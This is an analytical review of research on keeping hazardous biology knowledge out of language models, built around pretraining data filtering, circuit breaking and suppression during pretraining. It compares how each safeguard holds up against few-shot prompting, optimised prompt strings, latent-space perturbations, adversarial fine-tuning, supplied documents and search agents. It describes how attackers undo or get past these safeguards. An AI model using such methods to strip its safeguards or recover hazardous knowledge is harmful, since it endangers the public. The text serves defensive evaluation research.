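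One likely reason is that solved questions can help a model without teaching it the missing facts. They show what kind of answer tends to be right, and a filtered model can still use that pattern. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of hazardous biology, and the 16 examples add more text of that kind. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering especially robust to prompt attacks on cloze questions, where the model can't compare the four options. This is consistent with the examples mainly helping the model choose between options.

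The other attack uses an automated search to find a string of tokens that makes correct answers more likely when placed before a question. The researchers ran the search on 32 held-out questions and used the same string for the whole test. This attack requires more access than the few-shot attack because the attacker must see the model's token probabilities.

Here the ranking reversed, and filtering did better on average than CB or CB+LAT. This may be because an optimised string can bypass the rerouting and recover the knowledge in an unfiltered model, while a filtered model has much less to recover. Schwinn's optimised attack on circuit breakers, which succeeded every time, is consistent with this, although it targeted chat models' compliance rather than biology knowledge.

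O'Brien and colleagues identify the few-shot attack as the prompt attack that combining filtering with circuit breaking helps against, and call performance on their other tests comparable. Circuit breaking did not clearly improve a filtered model's defence against optimised strings, though there is no reported sign that it weakened that defence. The search for these strings was fairly short, so a more persistent attacker might get further against any of the nine models.

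### Latent-space attacks

In the latent-space attack, the attacker adds a perturbation to the model's activations on the prompt at five layers spread through the network. As with the optimised string, the team fitted one perturbation to 32 held-out questions, applied it to all the others, and repeated the attack three times.

Filtering resisted the attack better than CB+LAT on cloze questions, but CB+LAT did better on multiple-choice questions, where the attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models. The multiple-choice result was the only exception to filtering's lead over the post-training safeguards in the team's tampering tests. Adding CB or CB+LAT to the filtered models improved their resistance.

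O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation led the filtered models to use general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because the same perturbation has to work for every question. It can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated virology questions, but it could push the model towards the longest or most technical option, a trick that is useless in the cloze format.

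The robust subset still contains guessable questions, since the team removed only those that all three screening models had guessed. According to the published figures, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered about 696 of the full 1,273 questions (54.67%) from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 removed questions, all of which it had guessed, leaves about 291 of the remaining 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2 32B.

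The filtered models score 34% and 35% on these questions when they can read them. Llama 3.3 70B is ten times their size and may be better at spotting clues, so the comparison is rough. But the team chose the subset by removing questions that Llama had guessed correctly, which should make Llama's score unusually low. Enough clues remain for a perturbation to exploit, and some of the filtered models' apparent residual knowledge may be successful guessing.

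The experiment with extra multiple-choice practice is mild evidence against this explanation, since 98,764 practice documents raised scores by only 2 points. However, those documents came from MMLU's training data and would teach generally good habits for multiple-choice tests. A perturbation fitted to held-out questions of the same kind as the test could make the model use shortcuts that work on this benchmark in particular, such as choosing the longest answer.

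Filtering might instead leave a model with faint knowledge, enough to recognise a correct answer among four but not enough to make it the most probable answer in the cloze format. The perturbation might then be strengthening real knowledge. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the attack with the questions removed. If accuracy rose as much as before, the perturbation would be exploiting the answer options.

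The value of the combined defence's gain depends on how the attack works. If the attack teaches test-taking tricks, circuit breaking helps mainly by stopping the model from applying them to biology questions. That improves the defence's benchmark result without making it much harder for an attacker to learn anything useful. If the attack instead brings out faint knowledge, the gain is a real improvement in security.

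### Adversarial fine-tuning

Filtering has its largest advantage over post-training safeguards when the attacker trains the model on hazardous-domain text. O'Brien and colleagues ran a 10,000-step attack that trained on two passes through the papers behind the benchmark's questions. Two of their four runs updated all the weights, and the other two trained low-rank adapters. Mixing ordinary Wikipedia text into the papers did not make the attack stronger.

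The filtered models resisted this attack better than the unfiltered models with CB or CB+LAT, by more than an order of magnitude according to the team, although their scores still rose as they learned some of the subject from the papers. The team makes a much more cautious claim about the combined defence, which is that adding circuit breaking to filtering "might offer slight improvements" in tamper resistance. The paper's list of models describes the strong filter with CB+LAT as achieving state-of-the-art tamper resistance, but the paper describes filtering alone the same way elsewhere, so the description is little evidence of what the second layer adds.

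The gain should be small if fine-tuning removes circuit breaking early. O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. In a 10,000-step attack, filtering alone would then protect the model for nearly all of the training.

The plotted average may understate what an attacker could achieve, because it combines two fine-tuning methods and a real attacker would use whichever worked better. The shaded band also mixes the difference between the methods with chance variation between runs, so an overlap between two bands is hard to interpret. In separate experiments with false biology papers, O'Brien and colleagues found that a small change to the training schedule made fine-tuning slightly more successful, so the main attack, though strong, was not the strongest available to them.

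They also compared their attack with those in earlier studies. Che and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 16 steps, Tamirisa and colleagues for 500, and Qi and colleagues for 1,000. The new attack ran for ten times as many steps as the longest of these, but the earlier teams used larger batches, so their models saw more examples at each step. Multiplying steps by batch size gives up to 64,000 examples for both Tamirisa and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, compared with 160,000 for the new attack. By this measure, the new attack is still the largest in the comparison, at 2.5 times the size of the next largest.

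An attacker might also try to restore exactly what the filter removed. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 150 million tokens from the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. Fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the scientific papers raised the benchmark scores more, especially on cloze questions.

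This suggests that the main attack already used unusually good data. The benchmark's questions come from the same collection of papers as the training material, so that material matches the test much more closely than an attacker's material would match a real project. However, the team expects the gap to shrink for an attacker who has all the removed documents, not only the top-rated ones. They did not report this test for any model with circuit breaking.

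### How far the layers are complementary

The table summarises how each layer did against each attack. "CB" in the headings covers both versions of circuit breaking unless a cell names one.

| Attack | Filtering alone | CB alone | Filtering and CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Better than no defence, worse than CB | Better than filtering | Better than filtering alone |
| Optimised string in the prompt | Better than CB on average | Worse than filtering on average | No clear gain reported |
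| Latent-space perturbation | Weak on multiple choice, strong on cloze | CB+LAT better than filtering on multiple choice, worse on cloze | Better than filtering alone |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps | Best single layer by a wide margin | Much less resistant than filtering | Possibly slightly better than filtering alone |

Circuit breaking kept filtered models from using answers supplied in the prompt. However, benign fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking in unfiltered models, and no combination of defenses withstood a staged attack.

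O'Brien and colleagues call the two layers complementary, which is accurate in the sense that each covers attacks on which the other is weak. Filtering works well against fine-tuning but poorly against few-shot examples, and the reverse is true of circuit breaking. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect gets broader protection from using both.

Complementary layers could also reinforce each other, so that the combination resists an attack better than either layer alone. The conference version claims this for the combined models in general, but the evidence for it is weaker. On few-shot examples, for instance, circuit breaking (CB) was already the better single layer, so an improvement over filtering could come entirely from CB. The combination would have to beat CB alone to show reinforcement. Before any attack, the combination beats CB alone by about 4 points on the robust questions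 but doesn't beat CB+LAT alone.

The benchmark makes it hard to detect whether the strong filter and CB reinforce each other. The filter lowers the robust score by 7.6 points and CB lowers it by 13.5. If these effects added up, the model with both would score 21.9%, which is below the 25% expected by chance. Its measured score is exactly 25%. A model at chance can't show any benefit from a further safeguard, so the benefit has to show up under attack, where the published evidence consists of plots.

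The error bars on those plots show only how much the result varies when the researchers repeat an attack on the same model. They don't include variation from repeating the circuit breaking or the pretraining, since the suite has one model for each combination. The scores before attack suggest that this variation could matter. Adding LAT to circuit breaking lowers the robust score by 2.1 points in the unfiltered model but raises it by 4.5 with the weak filter and 2.8 with the strong one. There is no obvious reason for the effect to change direction, and some of it may be due to chance differences between training runs.

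O'Brien and colleagues report the gains on few-shot and latent-space attacks without qualification, but they hedge the gain on fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result matters most when the attacker has the weights, because someone who can fit a perturbation to the activations can usually fine-tune the model too, and will choose the attack that works best. Against such an attacker, the combined defence may be little better than filtering alone.

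The second layer, circuit breaking, helps more against an attacker who lacks data. The latent-space and optimised-prompt attacks needed 32 solved questions and the few-shot attack 16, whereas the fine-tuning attack used 24,453 papers. If good training data is harder to obtain than computing power, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, many would-be attackers will be limited to methods that need little data, and circuit breaking helps against at least some of these.

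### Limits of the model suite

All these results come from one family of models, one hazardous subject and one kind of post-training safeguard. Repeating the experiment from the beginning is expensive, since one pretraining run took about 15,600 processor-hours and the contract for all of the project's pretraining cost $476,000. But the team has released the models, so other researchers can add different safeguards to the filtered ones without repeating the pretraining.

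The models are also weaker than others of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. The unfiltered model scores 43% on the robust questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 65% and OLMo-2 7B scores 58%. Its score on cloze questions is only 11 points above chance, so even a perfect safeguard could lower it by no more than that. A more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the general biology left after filtering, and it isn't known whether circuit breaking would then matter more.

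None of the models had instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. According to EleutherAI, they often repeat themselves and don't do what users ask. The team could therefore test whether the models recognized correct answers, but not whether they would explain a method, plan a series of experiments or help someone correct a laboratory mistake. Circuit breaking might work better on these tasks than on multiple-choice questions, because a long answer contains more hazardous text that could trigger it. It might also work worse if later instruction tuning weakened the safeguard.

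The benchmark measures only proxy knowledge, so the results don't show how much either layer would hinder an actual attempt to build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that tests like theirs set only a lower limit on what an attacker could extract. A combination that withstood these attacks may fail against a better one. This caveat applies most to the optimised-prompt and latent-space attacks, which are sensitive to how well the researchers tune them.

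## Why can a filtered model still use hazardous documents in its context, and what prevents it?

Filtering only controls what a model learns in training. A model that never trained on a virology paper can still use it when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool fetches it. Circuit breaking largely prevented this in the models of O'Brien and colleagues, but their experiment did not measure how much circuit breaking also hinders people who want to read harmless biology.

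### The argument from in-context learning

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make the general argument. They discuss unlearning as a way to regulate content, where a developer wants a model to be unable to help with some task, such as developing bioweapons. "Ununlearning" is their word for putting knowledge into a model through the prompt, whether the model has lost that knowledge or never had it. The argument has five steps:

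1. A model's answers depend on the text in its context as well as on its weights.
2. Capable language models learn in context. Given a description of an unfamiliar concept or task, they can often work with it without further training.
3. Hazardous concepts consist largely of harmless ones, which the developer wants the model to keep.
4. A user can therefore describe a missing concept in terms the model still knows, and the model can then reason about it.
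5. This is true even of a model that never trained on the hazardous material, and no unlearning method can remove knowledge more thoroughly than that.

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows "big", "striped" and "cat", so a user can reintroduce the concept in one sentence by combining them. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" too, and the model could no longer recognise zebras. In their more realistic example, a model has lost the concept of a bomb but still knows enough chemistry to reason about one when a user describes it under another name.

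In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material. The claim is that an attacker can find a prompt for which

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}),$$

so that the model without the knowledge responds to the forbidden material about as the original model does.

The argument applies to filtering because its last step concerns exact unlearning, the strictest kind, which aims for a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. A perfectly filtered model already meets that standard, so improving the filter wouldn't solve the problem.

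Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments, so how well their argument applies to a particular model has to be tested. A weak model may be unable to use a description of an unfamiliar concept, so filtering should protect less against supplied documents as models improve. The breadth of the filter also matters. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues removed a good deal of ordinary biology, so their filtered models may lack some of the basic concepts needed to understand a hazardous paper.

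How well a model can use a document also depends on the task. Finding a fact in a passage is much easier than combining the passage with other knowledge to infer something it doesn't state. The tiger and bomb examples require this kind of inference, and a model could be poor at it even if it is good at finding facts.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which screens the queries a model receives and the responses it gives. They expect this to be imperfect too, because there are computational limits on what a filter can detect and because a query's harmfulness can depend on its context. They also consider explicitly teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits. The developer would then have to foresee the harmful uses, and an attacker could still divide a harmful task into questions that look innocent. An attacker could also learn from a refusal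 which recipes are worth pursuing.

Users of an open-weight model can run it without a separate screening step, so the defence against hazardous documents in the context has to be in the weights. Circuit breaking is a natural candidate for this defence.

### The open-book test

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the papers behind WMDP-Bio and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. They wanted questions with one correct answer that an expert would already know. A non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the prompt (open-book).

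The team tried to avoid some of the shortcuts that affect WMDP-Bio. They fixed the letter of the correct answer for each question in advance, and asked Claude to make the options similar in length and to avoid making the correct one the longest if possible. Each question also had to make sense to someone who had never seen the paper, since otherwise the closed-book version would be unfair.

O'Brien and colleagues present the scores in a bar chart without exact figures, but they report that the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when tested closed-book. With the abstract in the prompt, these models did much better, scoring only slightly below the unfiltered model. Filtered models with CB or CB+LAT resisted giving the correct answer even though it was in the prompt.

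These results agree with Shumailov and colleagues' argument, at least for finding facts in a text. Their formula, however, compares a filtered model that has the document with an unfiltered model that doesn't. The filtered models probably pass this test easily, because they nearly matched an unfiltered model that also had the document.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model kept a small lead because the best answers draw on both the passage and what the model already knows. If so, the lead could be small because the questions require little background knowledge, or because the filtered models still have most of the general biology they need.

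It is somewhat unclear how hard the questions are. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for anyone who has the abstract, but their instructions to Claude, printed in an appendix, ask for a challenging PhD-level open-book question. Answering it should take deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the source paper at hand. Claude may have followed these instructions only partly. A model with very little understanding can often answer a question written from a single abstract by choosing the option that shares the most words with the abstract.

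The comparison also doesn't show how much of the protection comes from combining the two layers. The chart in the conference version has bars for the unfiltered model, the filtered models, and the filtered models with CB or CB+LAT, but none for an unfiltered model with circuit breaking alone. Circuit breaking would probably protect that model about as well, because it acts on hazardous text whether or not the model knows the subject. The result shows that circuit breaking can make up for a weakness of filtering, but not that filtering helps when the document is in the prompt.

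The test is in one respect easier for the models than real use would be, because the model always gets the one relevant passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search tool with perfect retrieval. An attacker using an ordinary search engine would get a mix of useful and useless documents, and a filtered model may be worse than an unfiltered one at telling them apart.

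In other respects, the test may understate what supplied documents can do. The team trained all the models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words. An abstract fits within that length, but a full paper usually doesn't. The test therefore can't show whether a filtered model could combine many documents, as current models with much longer contexts can.

### How far circuit breaking's protection extends

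The test passages were abstracts, in their original scientific wording, from the collection of papers that the team treats as hazardous. The team probably also trained circuit breaking on that collection, in which case the test passages were very similar to the text that the safeguard was trained to disrupt. Circuit breaking may be less effective on a textbook chapter, a translation or a lecture transcript about the same subject.

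Circuit breaking may also be less effective on descriptions that avoid the usual terms. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an attacker who defines the forbidden concept in harmless words, and the resulting activations might not trigger the safeguard. Researchers could check this by paraphrasing the abstracts in plain language and repeating the open-book test. If a filtered model with circuit breaking then answered well, the safeguard would be responding mainly to vocabulary.

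Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model first to remove the safeguard, so it only protects against someone who uses the model as released. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the field needs tamper-resistant post-training methods that stop a model from reasoning about hazardous knowledge, as well as methods that remove the knowledge.

### What circuit breaking may cost legitimate readers

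A safeguard could pass the open-book test whether it stops the model from using any biology text or only hazardous text. Distinguishing the two requires a control in which the model answers questions about harmless biology with the relevant passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues do not describe such a control in their account of the experiment.

They do test knowledge of harmless biology closed-book, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They leave out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with WMDP-Bio. But a model can recall school biology from its weights and still fail to use a biology paper in the prompt, especially if the paper contains terms that resemble those in the hazardous collection.

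In EleutherAI's scores, adding circuit breaking barely changed the filtered models' results on LAMBADA, which requires a model to use a whole passage. Circuit breaking therefore doesn't seem to damage that ability in general. However, it lowered the HellaSwag score of the model trained with the strong filter, which suggests that some damage can reach text unrelated to biology.

Whether circuit breaking also blocks harmless biology is thus unanswered by these experiments, but the materials for an answer are available. The WMDP project published 66,360 general biology papers alongside the hazardous ones. Researchers could generate questions from their abstracts in the same way and give both sets of questions to the released models. For each set, let

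$$G = A_{\text{open}} - A_{\text{closed}},$$

where $A_{\text{open}}$ and $A_{\text{closed}}$ are the model's accuracy with and without the abstract. $G$ is the gain from having the text. A selective safeguard would bring $G$ close to zero for hazardous abstracts and leave it unchanged for general ones. If $G$ fell by a similar amount in both sets, the safeguard would simply have made the model bad at reading biology.

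Even this would be a fairly easy test, because a keyword filter kept the subjects of the hazardous questions out of the general papers. Many legitimate users work much closer to those subjects. A doctor may want a summary of a paper on how a virus evades immunity, and a vaccine researcher may need to compare several such papers. The open-book questions don't represent these users, since the team asked Claude for questions about how threats are made and told it to avoid biodefence.

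This drawback matters more in a filtered model. Filtering removes knowledge that some legitimate users need, but they can supply the relevant papers themselves. If circuit breaking also stops the model from using those papers, these users can't get its help with the subject without removing the safeguard. A developer who expects few such users may accept this, but one who releases a model for biomedical research probably can't.

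### Does a supplied document give an attacker anything new?

The main objection to worrying about supplied documents is that an attacker who has the document can read it without the model. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection themselves in a footnote to their paper's preprint. They note that an attacker who can attach a search tool to the model could also use the tool directly, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could do without it.

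Developers worry about what a model can help someone do, as well as what it reveals, because a person can have a hazardous document without being able to act on it. The objection is easiest to accept if disclosure is the only danger, since a model discloses nothing by repeating a hazardous fact that someone supplied in the prompt. The same is true of a private address, so it makes sense that Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument.

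A model could help such a person by explaining a difficult passage, combining several papers that use different methods, or adapting a general result to a particular situation. This is like the tiger example, where the user provides a definition and the model supplies the reasoning. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is then hard to separate the user's contribution to the outcome from the model's, since a small, harmless addition from the user may be all the model needs to reach a harmful conclusion.

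The open-book results can't settle this disagreement, because measuring uplift would require comparing people who have only the documents with people who also have the model. If a non-expert can easily answer the questions from the abstract, they don't need a model to do so, and the benchmark doesn't measure uplift. But a model that answers the questions does give its user something the abstract doesn't if they require the deep understanding that the instructions to Claude asked for.

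The objection also calls filtering itself into question. A filter can remove only text that the developer has collected, which in this case came mostly from public web pages and academic papers. An attacker can find much of it with a search engine. If public documents were all that an attacker needed, removing them from the training data would hardly reduce the danger. Anyone who thinks filtering is worthwhile therefore already assumes that a model can add something to the public literature.

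A model trained on thousands of hazardous papers can answer a question even if its user doesn't know which paper contains the answer, or that such a paper exists. The user of a filtered model has to find the right document first, which takes time and some expertise. O'Brien and colleagues seem to give this difficulty some weight, because they decided out of caution not to release the documents their filter had removed, even though these concern only proxy knowledge.

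On this view, supplied documents pose a fairly small danger when the user has to find, select and paste in each one, and a larger danger when the model can do this itself. Circuit breaking in one developer's model will make little difference if an attacker can instead give the documents to an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability that has no effective safeguards.

### Search agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which may let it search the web, read the results and search again. It can therefore do much of the work of finding hazardous documents that the user of a filtered model would otherwise have to do. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective where harmful information is easy to search for. Their experiment didn't include a search tool, and the model only received abstracts they placed in the prompt.

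*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) examines a related problem, how retrieval changes a model's behaviour. It compared Meta's Llama 3.2 without retrieval with three configurations of an agent called WikiAgent, on four benchmarks that measure refusals, bias and other safety behaviour. Retrieval significantly affected this behaviour, even when the agent retrieved only one document. The paper found no significant difference on benign content.

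The team improved retrieval, raising recall at five (the share of relevant documents that appear among the first five results) from 16.8% to 49.7%, but the safety problems remained. They suggest two possible explanations. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat its task as summarising information instead of judging whether a request is safe. Alternatively, the agent's instructions to retrieve and answer may override its safety instructions, which would fit their finding that prompts asking for safe behaviour helped only a little.

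These experiments did not involve filtered models or circuit breaking, and they mostly concern what a model is willing to say, whereas the open-book test concerns what it is able to answer. Together, the experiments and the test suggest that a search tool can weaken two safeguards, by supplying the knowledge that filtering kept out and by making the model less likely to refuse. Poor retrieval limits the first effect, since a model can't use a document that the tool doesn't find, but it doesn't seem to prevent the second.

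Circuit breaking should be less sensitive than refusal training to where a document comes from, since a text produces activations in the same way whether a user or a tool put it in the context. This is a reason to prefer circuit breaking for search agents, but it remains a prediction. Agents often work in many short steps, such as choosing a search term or deciding which page to open, and some steps may contain too little hazardous text to trigger the safeguard. A model can also help a user find a hazardous document by writing a good search query, even if it cannot then explain the document.

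### Reference material for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filtered model's ability to use supplied documents could be an advantage if the developer keeps the weights private. Much hazardous knowledge has legitimate uses in medicine and public health. A provider could train one filtered model for all users and keep the dual-use material in a separate database. When a trusted user's question requires this material, the system would retrieve the relevant documents and add them to the model's context. Other users would not have access to the database.

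Letting a filtered model retrieve hazardous documents only for trusted users is more secure than relying on an unfiltered model to refuse everyone else. An untrusted user who gets past an unfiltered model's refusals can obtain the hazardous information it learned in training, but a filtered model contains much less of that information. The provider can also withdraw a user's access, or remove a document from the database, without retraining the model. The open-book results suggest that trusted users would lose little accuracy, at least when retrieval works well.

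Restricting the database doesn't stop an untrusted user from pasting in a document found elsewhere. The provider would need to screen prompts for such material or add a safeguard like circuit breaking, which would also hinder trusted users. The provider might avoid this by keeping circuit breaking's low-rank adapters separate from the original weights. In principle, it could then run the model with the adapters for the general public and without them for trusted users.

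O'Brien and colleagues suggest gated access as a possibility but did not build or test it. Its security would depend largely on how well the provider chooses trusted users and protects their accounts. It also has no equivalent for open-weight models, because a developer who has released the weights can't control which documents people give the model or whether they keep the adapters in place.

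## Does a second layer make a filtered model costlier to fine-tune back?

A second layer can make a filtered model harder to fine-tune back, but how much harder depends largely on when the developer applies it. Glarou and Jaggi found that applying RMU after pretraining barely slowed an attacker. Training the model against some of the removed documents during pretraining raised the number of tokens the attacker needed by 3 to 20 times, though the attack still took very little data.

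They pretrained models with 113 million to 1,030 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Medicine stood in for the hazardous subject, and biology for the related knowledge a developer would want to keep. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. This cut was deliberately broad. On a labelled test set, it caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical.

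The attacker fine-tunes on biomedical articles from PubMed. The table shows how many million tokens the attacker needs to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. The ratio to filtering alone is in brackets.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.17 (1.34×) | 0.39 (3.05×) |
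| 224M | 0.12 | 0.17 (1.43×) | 0.47 (4.07×) |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.16 (1.40×) | 1.58 (13.53×) |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.15 (1.47×) | 2.09 (20.36×) |

Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens. For the largest model, the attacker needed about two and a half steps against filtering alone, between three and four against filtering with RMU, and 51 against filtering with suppression. Even those 51 steps used only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the roughly 20.6 billion in the model's pretraining.

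The comparison was fair to RMU. RMU used as much medical text as suppression did, and the team searched over its settings and kept the most resistant version that left the model's other abilities broadly comparable. They also tried circuit breaking and two other methods after pretraining, and all three were less resistant than RMU.

### How suppression during pretraining works

Most of the training is ordinary next-token prediction on the filtered corpus. At every 50th step, the developer adds a suppression step:

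1. Draw a batch from the most medical of the documents that the filter removed.
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next.
3. Change the weights to lower those probabilities, using a learning rate five times the current one (three times for the largest model).
4. Return to the filtered corpus and continue as before.

The third step is gradient ascent, which increases the ordinary next-token loss instead of reducing it.

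Unlike the penalty on harmful answers in refusal training, gradient ascent still has force when the model knows little about the subject. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a token, and $z$ the score that it converts into that probability. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, so gradient ascent pushes with a strength of 0.9 on a token whose probability is 0.1. But gradient ascent never stops pushing, so it tends to damage a finished model's other abilities. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps protect those abilities.

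Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter threshold for choosing suppression documents than for filtering, because a harmless document removed by mistake is only missing from the training data, while one in the suppression set trains the model against its content. They used only the top-ranked documents, which made up 5% of the corpus's tokens. On the test set, 94% of the documents above this threshold were medical, but about half of all medical documents fell below it.

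On the smallest model, they compared gradient ascent with six other losses. One stopped lowering a token's probability once it reached the level of uniform guessing, and another maximised entropy. Gradient ascent gave the most resistance for a given drop in general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues found the opposite with TAR, where maximising the attacked model's loss failed and maximising entropy worked. But they were altering an already trained model, with no ordinary pretraining between updates to repair the damage.

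Suppression adds about 2% to pretraining compute. It also increases memory use, by up to about 50% with AdamW (a common optimiser), because it keeps a second set of optimiser statistics.

### Separate optimiser states

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW doesn't use the latest gradient $g$ alone. For each weight it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

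$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

Leaving out some small corrections, it then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Glarou and Jaggi keep separate copies of these averages for pretraining and suppression, so the two tasks influence each other only through the weights. If the tasks shared averages, with the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only a tenth of $m$ on a suppression step would come from the new medical gradient. The rest would come mostly from recent pretraining gradients, and the raised learning rate would amplify those too. The medical gradient would then remain in $m$ and affect the next several ordinary steps.

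The difference was large in a 224-million-parameter model trained with AdamW. General loss rose by 0.09 with either shared or separate averages. With shared averages, loss rose by 25.2 on medical text and 54.1 on biology text, compared with 8.1 and 2.0 with separate averages. Despite its higher medical loss, the model with shared averages was easier to fine-tune back. It took 2.47 times as many tokens as filtering alone, while the model with separate averages took 3.35 times as many. Nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack, so a high loss before an attack is a poor guide to how long the attack will take.

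### The cost to general and biology performance

The next table shows the change in loss for the 1,030-million-parameter model before any attack, relative to the unfiltered model. In the question columns, a higher number means the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, which is worse for general and biology questions but better for medical ones.

| Defence | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
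|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Biology degrades the most of the subjects that the developer wants to keep. The suppressed model's loss on biology is 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, so on a geometric average it gives each token of the correct answer $e^{-0.59}$, or about 55%, of the probability that the unfiltered model does. The figure is 64% for filtering alone and 32% with RMU. The filter therefore causes most of the damage to biology in the suppressed model, whereas RMU adds considerable damage of its own and little resistance.

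Suppression is less selective in the smallest model, where it raises the biology loss by 1.01, compared with 0.49 for filtering alone. When the team began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining and kept the number of suppression steps the same, the 521-million-parameter model became somewhat more resistant. Fine-tuning it back took 16.01 times the tokens needed for filtering alone, up from 13.53, but its biology loss rose from 0.70 to 1.02. Making each suppression step stronger increases resistance only up to a point, after which general loss keeps rising but resistance hardly does.

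Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppression on an unfiltered corpus, though only with the smallest model. Suppression alone made the attack harder, but combining it with filtering gave much more resistance for the same general loss. They suspect that filtering matters more in larger models, which may have enough capacity to learn medicine from the ordinary steps despite the periodic suppression.

Only a developer who controls pretraining can get these gains. SGTM, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), also requires that control. It confines what the model learns from hazardous text to a set of parameters that the developer later removes. Undoing SGTM took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering, so it may be more a substitute for filtering than an addition to it.

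### Why suppression after pretraining wears off quickly

The choice of loss doesn't explain why suppression works better during pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi used gradient ascent during pretraining, the attacker needed 13.53 times as many tokens as for filtering alone. When they applied the same loss to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using documents from the same set, the attacker needed at most 1.06 times as many.

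RMU initially raised that model's loss on medical questions to 5.35 above the unfiltered model's, but the effect was short-lived. After about four fine-tuning steps, the model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, and the gap on medical questions had fallen to 1.63. The model with filtering alone had a gap of 1.54 when it reached the same point, so the attacker had removed almost everything that RMU added. With suppression during pretraining, the gap began at 5.33 and was still 2.32 when the model reached the same point, after ten times as many tokens.

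A likely reason is that RMU changes the model only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters them. RMU also updates only three layers. Once the attacker undoes that change, an ordinary filtered model remains. Suppression during pretraining can affect every layer while the model is still forming its internal representations, though O'Brien and colleagues haven't established which differences in those representations cause the resistance to tampering.

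If RMU is a wrapper, its cost to the attacker should be a roughly fixed amount that comes on top of the cost of learning the subject:

$$T_{\text{both}} \approx T_{\text{filter}} + T_{\text{wrapper}}.$$

The results fit this. At every model size, RMU added 0.04 or 0.05 million tokens of fine-tuning, which is about one step. The ratio of 1.47 looks large only because filtering alone resisted fine-tuning for so few steps. A fixed increase like this would also explain why adding circuit breaking to the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues improved their resistance to fine-tuning at most slightly.

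Tests on unfiltered models also suggest that the initial strength of a post-training safeguard is a poor predictor of how long it lasts. In the biology experiment of Tamirisa and colleagues, four methods other than TAR started with WMDP-Bio scores between 29.9% and 50.4%. After fine-tuning attacks, all four averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) shows that the results of such attacks can also depend on the learning rates researchers try. Some unlearning methods slowed relearning of the WMDP-Bio material, but only at small learning rates, and no method prevented relearning when the team tried a wide enough range.

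### Reconciling 0.10 million tokens with 305 million

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as were needed to undo filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. Most of this gap is probably because the two teams defined a successful attack differently.

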